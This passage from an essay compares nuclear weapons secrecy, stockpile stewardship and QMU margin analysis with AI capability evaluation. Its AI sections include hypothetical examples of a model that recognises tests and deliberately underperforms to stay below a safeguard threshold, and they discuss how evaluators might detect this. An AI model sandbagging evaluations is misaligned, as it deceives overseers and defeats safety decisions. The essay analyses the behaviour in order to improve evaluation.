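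Feynman gives all the credit to the lecture, which is more than his own account supports. The previous supervisor had become absorbed in making the machines print tables that nobody needed, so the change of boss must have helped. The group had also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Still, some of the improvements look like the work of people who knew what they were calculating. They worked nights without supervision and invented several of the programs. They had previously gone back and redone the calculation when they found an error in a deck of 50 cards. Then they noticed that an error affected only the neighbouring cards at first, so they recomputed a small deck of about ten cards around it while the main deck kept running, and then put in the corrections.

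### Accident reports

The armed forces kept nuclear weapons on bombers and missiles and at bases, so accidents happened while the weapons were in military hands. Sandia designed many of the devices that were supposed to make such accidents harmless. Its engineers needed to know what fires and crashes had done to real weapons, but a military agency had much of that information in its files.

William Stevens worked on nuclear weapons safety for three decades. He first handled nuclear weapons as an Army officer in 1952 and later joined Sandia, where he worked on the warhead for the country's first long-range ballistic missile before gradually moving into safety. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) covers safety, security and control from 1949 to 1996. It includes sections on the accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two accidents in 1964,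 and the accidents at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in January 1968.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, sent the laboratories numerical safety standards. The chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident such as a fire or a crash was to be no more than one in a million. Walske did not say how to achieve this, and he expected it to add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon. Sandia set up a nuclear weapon safety department that year and put Stevens in charge. He was not convinced at first that accidents posed a grave threat to the country, but reading the military's accident reports persuaded him that nobody could take the weapons' safety for granted. Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia since 1952, became its leading advocate for safety. PBS's *The Accident Report* describes both men as shocked when they realised how vulnerable the weapons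 were.

In response, a Sandia team under Stan Spray burned, baked and crushed weapon components to find out how they failed. Over the following two decades the laboratories worked out the approach to preventing accidental detonation that they still use. None of the American accidents had caused a nuclear detonation, which may help to explain why the reports had alarmed so few people before. Anyone who read about a single crash would have learned that the weapon had not gone off. The pattern across accidents was easier to see with the whole file and a knowledge of how the components were meant to work.

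Compartmentalization is less clearly to blame here. Sandia had formed its first systems safety group in 1960 and took part in the military's safety studies from about then, so some of its people certainly knew about some of the accidents. Stevens had apparently worked on those studies, and nobody seems to have refused him the accident reports when he wanted them. By 1968, though, Sandia had a department whose job was to look at them. The reports are therefore weaker evidence against secrecy than the Oak Ridge case, where the Army deliberately kept the information apart. They are nearly as good as evidence that people may not know what to ask, because an experienced engineer with a clearance could work on these weapons for years before reading the file changed his mind.

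Stevens's history was itself restricted. He wrote it as an unclassified document so that later engineers could understand why Sandia had chosen one technical option over another. Sandia marked it for internal distribution only, with a notice on the cover against citing or quoting it in any publication without approval. Government agencies and their contractors could get it, but anyone else had to ask. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2014 and later posted the copy the government released. Eric Schlosser, whose *Command and Control* is the best-known book on American nuclear weapons accidents, calls it "the best and most thorough history of nuclear weapons safety". An engineer at a chemical plant might have learned a good deal from it, but was unlikely to request a document that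 almost nobody outside the weapons programme knew about.

Covert biological weapons programmes had a similar problem. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied several of them, found that the secrecy that hid them from outsiders also slowed learning inside them. This is to be expected when work relies heavily on tacit knowledge, because people can't pick up a skill from colleagues they aren't allowed to watch. The slow learning was good for everyone outside these programmes, but it has no such benefit in an organisation that exists to find dangers.

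### Klaus Fuchs

The spying at Los Alamos makes Groves's position much stronger. At least two scientists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets to the Soviet Union during the war, and neither knew about the other. Fuchs, a member of the British mission, gave his handlers detailed information about the bomb's design. He was also friends with Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory and used Fuchs's car, the one Fuchs delivered secrets in, to drive to Albuquerque when his wife died there.

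The Department of Energy notes that Hall's material was important partly because it confirmed what Fuchs had said. When scientists know about one another's work, they can check it, but a foreign government with two spies among them can also check one spy's reports against the other's. With narrower compartments, the Soviet Union might have had two fragments that didn't overlap and no good way to tell whether either was reliable.

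The compartments that did exist also seem to have worked. Shapin writes that Fuchs appears to have known little about how the project produced plutonium. The most likely reason is the separation between sites, and the same kind of separation hid the danger at Oak Ridge. Any assessment that counts that danger as a failure of the policy should also count Fuchs's limited knowledge of plutonium production as a success.

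It is unclear how much more Groves could have kept secret by compartmentalizing Los Alamos itself. When the British arrested Fuchs in 1950, David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs "was not on the edge of things, he was in the middle". People in such central positions need many secrets to do their jobs, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have given Fuchs most of the secrets his work required. Officials responded with more political vetting and tighter compartments. According to Shapin, this put the growth of the American arsenal at risk, because the laboratories needed as many talented scientists and engineers as they could get.

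Secrecy between insiders could leave the country's own leaders knowing less than the enemy. Roosevelt never told his vice-president, Harry Truman, about the bomb, and Truman learned of it only on becoming president in April 1945. When he told Stalin that summer about a terrible new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because Fuchs's reports had already reached him.

### Several teams testing one model

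An AI developer may have one team testing a model's ability to hack, another testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and a third, the alignment team, testing whether it behaves as its makers intend. The developer has good reasons to keep some of their results apart. A biology tester doesn't need the log of a successful network attack, and every extra reader might leak it.

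In the invented example, the model solved 41 of 100 break-in tasks, and its maker would have added safeguards at 50. Suppose the alignment team has found that this model can often detect when it is being tested, and that it then deliberately fails about a fifth of the tasks it could solve. If it did the same on the break-in tasks, its real score is 41 / 0.8, or about 51, and it should have had the safeguards.

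Neither team could discover a mistake by checking only its own work. The hacking team sees nothing unusual in a score of 41, so it has no reason to ask the alignment team about it. The alignment team has an interesting finding about the model's behaviour but doesn't know that a release decision depends on ten percentage points. The executive who approves the release sees a score below the threshold. *Security Classification of Information*, a study of how the American government classifies information, lists among the harms of secrecy the wrong decisions people make because need-to-know rules or clearance requirements kept relevant information from them.

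Government secrecy could add another barrier. If officials share a result obtained under Executive Order 14409 with only two or three cleared people at a company, those people may not include the colleague who knows why the result is too low.

The alignment team could share its finding without much risk, because "this model holds back when it recognises a test" contains no instructions for breaking into anything. The Oak Ridge staff also needed only a small part of what Los Alamos knew, and Feynman describes that part as elementary. But the colonel still had a real decision to make, because explaining how neutrons behave partly explains how the bomb works. Some findings about AI models carry the same risk. If the biology team discovers a prompting method that doubles the model's score, the hacking team should try it, but a criminal who heard about it could use it too.

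A rule that staff may ask for any result they need would not solve the problem, because the hacking team doesn't know that it needs anything. The developer would do better with a few people who read every team's results and know enough about the tests to notice when one result undermines another. They should also spend time watching the tests, since Segrè found the tank by walking past it and would not have found it in a report about assays. Like Fuchs, these people would have broad access to secret work, so the developer would have to consider the risk of leaks when choosing them.

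## How were weapons assessed once they could not be tested?

Compartmentalized secrecy could hide a mistake from the people able to spot it, but until 1992 the weapons laboratories had a check that didn't depend on security clearances. They exploded the weapon under the Nevada desert and measured the result. After Congress stopped the tests, funding disappeared within months and left huge experimental assemblies hanging unfinished over the desert, according to *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) by Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos.

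Nuclear testing stopped for political reasons, not because anyone had decided that scientists knew enough to manage without it. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a Soviet moratorium in August 1985, and *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) recounts how Democrats in Congress pressed two reluctant Republican administrations to agree to stop if other countries did. The warheads stayed in service, and every year somebody had to say whether they would still work. AI evaluators also have to judge the chance of an event that nobody is willing to stage.

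### What the old tests left unknown

Engineers can still test most of a nuclear weapon. Sandia flies warheads on their missiles with a mock nuclear package inside, and tests the non-nuclear components on the ground. But according to a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, some of what happens in the real nuclear package cannot be reproduced outside a nuclear explosion, because its parts work together very closely and quickly, at extreme temperatures and pressures (GAO, 2006). The process is also nonlinear, so a small change in one part can make a large difference to the outcome.

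The laboratories did have a large archive from the roughly 1,000 nuclear tests the United States had carried out. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that the 928 tests in Nevada still inform its work on today's weapons. But most of the tests measured broad results, such as how much energy the weapon released. According to GAO, only a few collected data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the nuclear package. In a 2009 evaluation, the National Academies' National Research Council added that designers had rarely tested a weapon near the point where it would fail. The archive was therefore much better evidence that weapons had worked than of how close they had come to failing.

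The weapons' designers had generally planned for a life of about 20 years, but by 2006 many of the weapons were close to 30 years old. Materials don't always age gradually, so a part that has changed little in two decades may change a lot in the third. Replacing a part is also risky, because the new one might not match the old one exactly. Each weapon was essentially handmade, and the government had dismantled some of the original production lines. Each small repair therefore takes the warhead a little further from the version that was tested.

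### Stockpile stewardship

Victor Reis took charge of defence programmes at the Energy Department in August 1993 and had to find a substitute for testing. In *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), an interview with Los Alamos's own magazine, Reis recalls asking each laboratory for a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist, and taking them away for a "truth-be-told" meeting. He told them that they probably wouldn't be building or testing any more weapons. Reis thinks the laboratories were sceptical of his plan at first but willing to try it if they got the resources. The Defense Department was blunter, since it always tested its aeroplanes before flying them.

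The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, starts with inspection. Staff examine ageing weapons and open a formal investigation when they find something that might matter. Scientists also run experiments on parts and materials, including "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories use the results in computer simulations of the whole explosion and check those simulations against the archive of old tests.

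These simulations contain parameters, known as knobs, that scientists adjust until the output agrees with experimental data. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) calls this process tuning. In the 2009 evaluation, four knobs stood in for processes that the laboratories could not yet describe from basic physics. Tuning makes it harder to know how much to trust a simulation. If scientists have adjusted the code until it reproduces an old test, its agreement with that test is weak evidence that it will correctly predict how a 35-year-old warhead with some new parts would perform.

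The last element is a yearly judgement. Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did so, and said somebody should ask them every year. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* describes how the answer now reaches the president. The team responsible for a warhead analyses it, and several levels of reviewers, including a red team with members from the other laboratories, review the analysis. Each director then writes to the Energy Secretary about whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing. A separate group, including retired weapons designers, advises the military commander in charge of nuclear forces, who reports to the Defense Secretary. The two secretaries send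 the president a joint letter.

The letters make a named person responsible for the assessment and give that person a regular opportunity to say that the method has stopped working. Without that opportunity, asking for a test could have meant starting a political fight. The directors also had some motive to ask, as the laboratories had traditionally opposed a test ban. Reis says that many people in the weapons community now consider the stockpile more robust than it was when testing stopped. This is hardly independent evidence, because he founded the programme and was talking to one of the laboratories it pays for. However, the government's 2018 review of nuclear policy also found no need to resume testing.

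### Margins and uncertainties

A director who has to write such a letter must turn thousands of measurements and simulations into a judgement. In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. Scientists list the things that must go right for the weapon to work. For each one, they estimate how well it will perform and how badly it could perform before the weapon failed. The margin, M, is the difference between these two estimates, and the uncertainty, U, is how far off that difference could be. The scientists then divide M by U.

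Suppose that a weapon fails if some measure of performance falls below 100, and the best estimate for an ageing warhead is 130. The margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 10, then

M / U = (130 − 100) / 10 = 3.

The margin is three times the possible error, U, so the warhead would probably still work if the estimate were somewhat off. If the scientists have overlooked something and U is really 30, the ratio drops to 1, even though the warhead and the best estimate of its performance are unchanged. The true performance could then be right at the failure point. A high ratio may therefore mean that the weapon is sound, or that its assessors have missed ways they could be wrong.

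The uncertainty, U, must include possible error in both the failure point and the estimate of performance. The National Academies give the example of an electrical component that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a supply that delivers 150, give or take 10. The margin, M, is 50 volts, U is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and the ratio M/U is about 3.3. A ratio far above 1 is grounds for confidence, while a ratio not much above 1 means the system needs a careful look.

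The laboratories even defined U differently. According to a comparison of their 2007 practice in the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, Livermore and Sandia took U as one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely results spread, while Los Alamos took it as two. In the warhead example, a standard deviation of 10 gives a ratio of 3 under the first convention and 1.5 under the second, so two laboratories that agreed on the margin and the standard deviation could still send Washington ratios that differed by a factor of two.

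GAO had found much confusion of this kind in 2006. Livermore and Los Alamos calculated and combined uncertainties differently, and a technical review had found "differing and sometimes diverging views of what QMU really was". Officials said the method was 10 per cent complete at the end of the 2004 financial year, but they couldn't show GAO how they had measured this. In summer 2007, a Sandia representative put that laboratory's figure at one per cent.

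### The National Research Council's evaluation

Congress asked for an outside evaluation because the government wanted to use QMU to approve a new warhead design without a test explosion. The committee visited all three laboratories and saw classified material. It wrote its report in secure facilities, and government officials reviewed the text before a public version was released, with the secret details kept in a separate annex. This arrangement is relevant to AI because the public version explains the method and criticises it at length without revealing the values of M and U for any real weapon.

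The National Research Council concluded that QMU was "a sound and valuable framework" and that the laboratories should use it more. Weapons scientists had long paid attention to margins, and QMU required them to put numbers on their uncertainties too. They could then direct money and experiments at the largest uncertainties. They could also track the ratio of margin to uncertainty for an ageing part from year to year and replace the part before the margin ran out. Los Alamos told the committee that its analysis of one warhead with a small margin had led to two design changes that should widen the margin, and had allowed the laboratory to close a nine-year-old investigation.

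The reservations were serious, however. In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories explicitly applied the method to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed was most important. They had not yet applied it to safety, security or human error. A good ratio on one measure does not rule out the weapon failing in some other way, and the committee found the list of measures incomplete.

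Most of the doubts in the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* concerned uncertainty, the U in QMU. The laboratories estimated it mainly by running a simulation many times with slightly different inputs and seeing how much the output changed. This shows how much the inputs matter according to the code, but it can't reveal a physical process that the code omits. The committee knew of processes that scientists had recognised as potentially important but had still not modelled. The codes represented others only crudely, and even the best supercomputers could not run the most detailed versions accurately enough. It was also somewhat circular to use a code to measure the consequences of its own faults.

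Combining the uncertainties was a further problem. In the voltage example, the committee added the two errors together, but warned that this might not be valid in more complicated cases. Adding overstates the total when errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, because they will often partly cancel, while errors that share a cause may occur together. The committee thought the laboratories would need a better way of combining errors even if they had estimated each one correctly.

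It also wanted them to separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single U mixes together. An analysis might give a 90 per cent chance of success for either of two reasons. Manufacturing may be uneven, so that one device in ten is a dud. Anyone who uses two devices then has a 99 per cent chance that at least one will work. Or the devices may be practically identical, and the scientists may be 90 per cent sure about some property of a material in all of them. Using two devices doesn't help in this case, because there is a 10 per cent chance that every device in the stockpile is a dud.

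The method depends on judgement. Scientists can compare a simulation with past tests, but they have no formula for how wrong it will be about an untested case, so they must decide whether that case is close enough to the old ones. The committee wrote that QMU "cannot be reduced to a black box of mathematical formulas" and recommended that the laboratories do all they could to keep experienced designers.

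### The same ratio for an AI model

A weapon fails when its performance falls too low, but an AI model becomes dangerous when its ability rises too high, so a model's margin is how far it is below the danger threshold. Suppose a developer has decided that a model is dangerous if it can solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the model being tested solves 40 per cent. The margin, M, is 20 points. With 100 tasks, the sampling error (chance variation from which tasks the evaluator happened to write) is about 5 points. The evaluator also thinks better elicitation might raise the score by up to 15 points.

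Adding the errors directly gives a U of 5 + 15 = 20 and a ratio of 1. The alternative is to combine them in quadrature, which means squaring each error, adding the squares and taking the square root:

U = √(5² + 15²) = √250 ≈ 15.8, so M / U ≈ 1.3.

Adding the two errors directly is the more prudent choice here, although it assumes that both are at their worst at once. The second figure combines them in quadrature, which is appropriate for independent errors that could go either way. Sampling error fits that description, but under-elicitation doesn't, because it makes the score too low and almost never too high. Neither ratio would justify much confidence.

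The table shows what happens to the ratio when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Errors combined | M / U, added directly | M / U, in quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 and 15 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 400 tasks instead of 100 | 2.5 and 15 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Two standard deviations for sampling | 10 and 15 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| More elicitation: score stays at 40, doubt halves | 5 and 7.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
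| Danger threshold uncertain by 10 points | 5, 15 and 10 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Writing 300 more tasks would take a lot of work and gain almost nothing. Another month of elicitation would be far more useful, even if it didn't change the score. The committee valued QMU for this kind of guidance on where to spend effort. Developers are also unsure where the danger begins, as the last row shows.

The committee's distinction between kinds of uncertainty matters even more for AI. Every copy of a model has the same abilities, so a 10 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold is a 10 per cent chance that all the copies are, including those criminals are using.

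The 15 points are the weakest part of the calculation. An evaluator could estimate this figure from how much more capability later teams found in earlier models than the first team did. If those results are secret, she has only her own organisation's record, and she is likely to underestimate how much her tests miss. Secrecy about one model can therefore make U less reliable for the next, even when nobody has hidden anything about the next one.

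### Deadlines and trust in the codes

*Repairing Credibility* (Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, 2012) used 13 interviews and an analysis of documents to study how nuclear tests had also affected the way people at the laboratories worked together. Specialists in different fields often disagreed about a design, and a test gave them a date by which they had to settle their differences. Programme milestones replaced tests after 1992 and put less pressure on them to agree, because a group can reach a milestone by writing a report that leaves a disagreement unresolved.

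Older designers also told Sims and Henke that they feared younger colleagues trusted the simulation codes too much. A designer who has seen a test contradict a prediction has a reason for caution that is hard to get from a manual. Thirteen interviews are not many, and people near retirement often think their successors lack something. But the complaint fits what Los Alamos designers had told other researchers in the 1990s. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013) reports that they considered judgement essential for knowing which parts of a code to believe.

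Sims and Henke point out that the laboratories' account of their own knowledge also helped them get funding. Congress had to believe that the laboratories could vouch for the weapons without tests, but might lose this ability without new machines and staff. GAO put spending on the six main scientific programmes at over $7 billion from 2001 to 2005. Both claims may have been true, but when a director expressed confidence in the stockpile or worry about lost skills, outsiders had to remember that both statements supported the same budget.

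A model's release date can also serve as a deadline that forces an AI company's testers to agree on a recommendation, as a nuclear test once did for weapons specialists. But the specialists knew the morning after a test whose prediction had been closer. After a model's release, months may pass without any harm that outsiders can see, and this doesn't establish whether the testers who called the model safe were right or just lucky.

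### "Uninvention"

The worry about younger designers was part of a larger argument by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who proposed in 1995 that the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Designing them depended heavily on tacit knowledge, which passes between people who work together. If testing had ended for good, the designers with this knowledge would gradually retire and die. Their successors would have the documents but might lack the judgement to tell whether a change in an ageing warhead mattered.

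According to Buffett's summary of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence, designers at Los Alamos said that they couldn't write down everything a newcomer needed, and several called the work an art. A new designer took about five years to become useful and ten to become fully experienced. MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how the weapons had spread. Soviet scientists received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945 but didn't test their own until 1949. Britain took about five years to produce a copy, even though British scientists had worked on parts of the original. Copying should have been quicker if documents were sufficient.

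The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The British case has some of the same weakness. The designers' estimate of five to ten years is better evidence, though they were judging the difficulty of their own work.

McNamara raises a different objection. Nearly 15 years after the last test, nobody was openly challenging the credibility of the American arsenal, although many of the most experienced designers had left. Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories intended to approve without testing. She thinks MacKenzie and Spinardi paid too little attention to the laboratories as communities, where newcomers absorb an identity and a sense of purpose along with the skills. Her fieldwork shows how precarious this felt inside the laboratories.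 One senior engineer, whose office was covered in souvenirs from 20 years of tests, asked her, "how do you save a dying culture?"

Her objection shows that confidence survived, but not that knowledge did. If younger designers did trust the codes too much, confidence could even rise as knowledge declined, and without a test nobody would notice. A stronger objection to the word "uninvention" comes from Ritchie (2023), who agrees in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that tacit knowledge erodes but thinks a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do it. Losing a skill would then cause delay and expense. But a delay of several years is still a serious problem for an organisation that has to sign an assessment every year.

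The last weapons scientists trained during nuclear testing are nearing retirement. A designer who was 30 when testing stopped is 64 in 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts the astrophysicist Guzik, who arrived as a doctoral student in 1987 and joined the staff in 1989, among the last generation apprenticed in nuclear testing. In *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, lists preserving the knowledge of retiring staff among the main challenges and hopes that a continuous digital record of each weapon's design and manufacture will help.

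### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost knowledge involves a material with the code name Fogbank. The government had made it for a warhead in the 1980s and then stopped. When the government needed more to refurbish the warhead, it couldn't make the material. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

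Los Alamos's own account of the episode, from the same year, reports that staff eventually rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the new material wasn't good enough. They found that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods were removing. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down or told anyone who asked.

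The Fogbank case goes beyond tacit knowledge, which a skilled worker can demonstrate even without being able to explain it. Nobody at the original plant knew the crucial fact in any form. The process depended on something in its surroundings and stopped working when those surroundings changed. Staff did regain the ability to make the material, which supports Ritchie's view that a determined state can usually get back what it has lost. In November 2026, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the country had also regained the ability to produce a different specialised weapons material.

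The result of an AI evaluation could easily depend on a detail that nobody recorded. Suppose that a team gets a high score from a model on a test of dangerous capabilities, partly because its software shows the model each error message in full. The team doesn't record this because it doesn't think of it as part of the method. Two years later, another team follows the written instructions with newer software that shortens the messages, gets a lower score from a similar model, and concludes that the new model is safer. A longer report wouldn't have prevented this, because the first team would still have left the detail out. It would have had to keep the old software, the complete logs and access to the old model, so that others could rerun the test and find the difference. A secret programme can do this as well as an open one if it keeps the material after the project ends and allows later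 teams to see it.

### Where AI differs from weapons

AI evaluators can repeat a test as often as they like, whereas testing a warhead by exploding it destroys it. But running the same 100 tasks every night for a month only averages out random variation between runs. The 5 points of sampling error come from the choice of tasks, so the evaluator can reduce them only by writing more tasks. Repetition also does little about the 15 points unless she tries something new each time.

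AI evaluators also can't release a model to see whether a stranger uses it to shut down a hospital network. The stewards of the nuclear stockpile could check their simulations against the results of about 1,000 real explosions. Evaluators have no such record of AI catastrophes, only simulated networks and a few minor incidents, and must judge how far these resemble a real attack on a defended target. The National Academies' committee found no formula for that kind of judgement even for nuclear weapons, where there is far more data.

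Unlike a warhead, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. If the model that scored 40 per cent had held back as much as the one in the earlier break-in example, its real score would be 50 per cent, which would halve the margin and cut the ratio from 1 to 0.5. More runs wouldn't help, since the model could hold back in all of them. An evaluator has to check for this separately, for example by comparing the model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in tasks it takes for ordinary work.

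The greatest practical difference is that the laboratories have assessed some of the same warhead types every year for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months. The laboratories can start each assessment from the last one and see a slow decline in a ratio. Anyone who had used GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the British institute's hardest network to predict GPT-6 Astra's performance would have been badly wrong.

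The National Research Council thought that the laboratories could in principle approve a new warhead without a test if it was close enough to designs they had already exploded, and told them to find ways of measuring closeness. Nobody has a good measure of closeness for AI models, and a new model that resembles the old one in most ways may still have abilities that the old one lacked, so the old score is soon of little use. An evaluator can still carry forward the method, including a record of how far off each earlier estimate was. If later teams added 8, 22 and 12 points to the first scores of the last three models, those figures give her a better basis for the next U than a guess of 15.

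## Can review inside the secret world replace open peer review?

Once the American nuclear weapons laboratories could no longer test their weapons by exploding them, they depended more on colleagues to find their mistakes. In open science, any competent reader can object to a published paper. A weapons scientist hears objections only from reviewers who are cleared to see the secret material and did not produce the work. Only Livermore and Los Alamos design the nuclear part of American weapons, so most of the people qualified to object work for the author's own laboratory or its one rival.

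### Secret journals

During the Cold War, scientists at the national laboratories accepted secrecy and rebuilt much of ordinary scientific life inside it. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees.

One secret journal is unusually well documented because officials nearly closed it. The Pentagon had published the quarterly Journal of Defense Research since 1969, and every paper in it was classified Confidential or Secret. The Defense Science Board (1985), which advises the Pentagon, found that the journal rejected 32 per cent of papers, accepted 48 per cent only with changes, and accepted the remaining 20 per cent as written. The refereeing was therefore evidently real.

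About 1,200 copies went out in 1985. Defense Department contractors received 60 per cent of them and the department itself 34 per cent. The Energy Department's laboratories, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories, got about 36 copies, or 3 per cent.

Some officials thought even this readership was too wide. In 1984 a board that reviewed Pentagon periodicals unanimously judged the journal a significant security risk and recommended closing it. It objected that each recipient worked in a single discipline and had no need to see papers from the others. The Defense Science Board replied that people working on lasers are physicists and engineers whose skills happen to apply to lasers at the moment, and that they need to communicate with other fields. The Oak Ridge case supports this reply. If officials had sent each paper only to people with a proven need for it, the journal would have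 reached few readers who didn't already know what they were looking for.

The journal survived the dispute, but the Defense Science Board recommended dropping the journal's unclassified abstracts, the only part that scientists without a security clearance could have read. The board also noted that classified conferences used the same security procedure as the journal: an official considered the whole audience before clearing each paper. The board knew of no security violation involving the journal.

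In 2013 American intelligence agencies started a refereed journal for secret cybersecurity research, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*. Readers can get it only on classified networks, according to its page at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Reviewers volunteer. The journal has one submission deadline a year, 11 July, and holds later papers for the following year. An evaluator who finished testing an AI model in August would have to wait for the next round, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

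Outsiders cannot always find out what such a journal covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* reports that the NSA blacked out many of the titles when it released the contents pages of the first three volumes. One of the withheld titles had already appeared in a public report by the Government Accountability Office.

Los Alamos is more open about its own classified journal, Weapons Review Letters. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) lists the titles of all 35 papers in a collection on early fusion research. Fourteen of the papers were unclassified and also appeared in an open journal. Reading the others requires a clearance and permission. In an earlier collection on the Manhattan Project, 23 of the 46 papers appeared openly. Both collections are histories of work from decades ago, and the open share of current research is presumably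 much smaller.

A secret journal lets cleared colleagues find errors and build on one another's results, but it does little for the rest of science. In an account published by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, many scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia describe being cut off from their fields once they began classified work. Some academics refused to send them early copies of papers. Most of the scientists regretted that their secret research did nothing to advance their disciplines.

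### A calculation done by hand

Scientists who work in secret also struggle to answer critics in public. In 1954 a popular book accused Los Alamos of stalling work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during the war, wrote a reply that year, but the government kept it classified for decades. Even after its release, Bethe planned only to put it in the laboratory's archives, to avoid reviving old controversies. He changed his mind when another popular book gave what he thought was a wrong impression of the work, and his *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* appeared in 1982. It describes how one man, without being asked, checked the secret case for the first hydrogen bomb concept and overturned it.

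Edward Teller came up with the concept. Calculations by his group between 1944 and 1946 suggested that they understood one essential part reasonably well, although no computer of the time could do the full calculation. In autumn 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, Teller urged a full-scale programme. A secret advisory committee chaired by Oppenheimer had technical doubts, but early in 1950 President Truman told the laboratory to go ahead.

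Most of Los Alamos then began preparing an experiment on a different part of the concept. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician in the theoretical division, took it on himself to check the part that Teller's group thought it had solved. The laboratory planned to use ENIAC, an early electronic computer, but people feared it would be too slow. According to Teller's account in Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Ulam and one helper set out to do the same calculation "by straightforward hand computation".

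Ulam and a colleague named Everett soon found that the 1946 calculations were wrong. That summer Ulam and the physicist Enrico Fermi found further difficulties. *The Super, The System, and Its Critical Problems*, a history of the project, also credits Françoise Ulam and others for their work on the hand calculations. A later run on ENIAC seems to have convinced nearly everyone who examined the problem, except Teller and John Wheeler, that the concept was impractical.

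Ulam could do this because he had a clearance, understood the problem and didn't belong to Teller's group. He also redid the calculation from scratch instead of reading through the old one. But nobody had asked for the check, and it came after the president's decision. The mistake had stood for about four years. Open publication might have exposed it sooner, but few people anywhere could have done the work, and the theoretical division had shrunk to eight scientists in 1946.

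The laboratory also kept preparing Teller's experiment at full speed after Ulam's results cast doubt on the whole programme. Bethe writes that people at Los Alamos blamed Teller for leading the country into a large programme when he must have known that the calculations were very incomplete, but that nobody blamed him for the errors in them.

Bethe was hardly neutral, since he admits he wrote in some anger and his friendship with Teller had cooled during the war. But Mark Chadwick, a senior Los Alamos manager, gives the same outline in *The spark of the Super* (2026). He writes that calculations, first by people and then by machines, kept showing that the first concept would fail. In 1951 Teller and Ulam came up with a different one, which worked when the laboratory tested it the next year. Chadwick also quotes Richard Garwin, who helped design the test device, as saying that Ulam deserves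 credit "for provoking Teller to do a real calculation".

### Eight hundred reviews a year

The laboratories no longer leave such checks to individual initiative. In their 2015 report on peer review, the National Academies estimate that each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews of nuclear weapons work a year. About half involve only the laboratory's own staff. At Livermore and Los Alamos, roughly half of the rest bring in only people from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and the others include at least some people from outside it. These outsiders include academics, military customers and scientists from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

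The figure of 800 is approximate. The laboratories counted reviews differently, and their reviews range from fairly casual consultations with colleagues to carefully managed examinations of high-stakes work. When the committee visited, Livermore and Los Alamos had written rules for the major reviews but none for deciding when other work needed a review, who should take part or what should happen to the findings.

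Sandia can test most of what it makes and has detailed written procedures, but it has no American rival with the same range of expertise. Its director can call on an assessment team that is separate from the projects it examines. The team's members all come from Sandia and serve for up to three years. The committee found that outside experts only occasionally joined reviews of Sandia's components, although the laboratory's new guidance, completed the month the committee visited, called for many more of them.

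The committee worried that in-house reviewers may be too close to a technology to see its subtle weaknesses. According to the National Academies, people with different experience can help a review avoid groupthink, though they cost more and need time to learn the subject.

The companies that run the weapons laboratories for the government appoint visiting committees of outside experts, which typically meet one to four times a year to advise on the quality and direction of research. The National Academies consider these committees essential but do not count their work as peer review, because most of the members are not weapons scientists. A visiting expert can ask why a laboratory is neglecting a subject but probably can't find a mistake in a simulation code. Preparing for the visits also takes staff away from research.

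### Rival teams

The most thorough review after nuclear testing ended was of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately examined its design, test history and inspection results to decide whether it still met its military requirements and which parts needed replacing. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in Albuquerque, and the other from Livermore and Sandia's branch in California.

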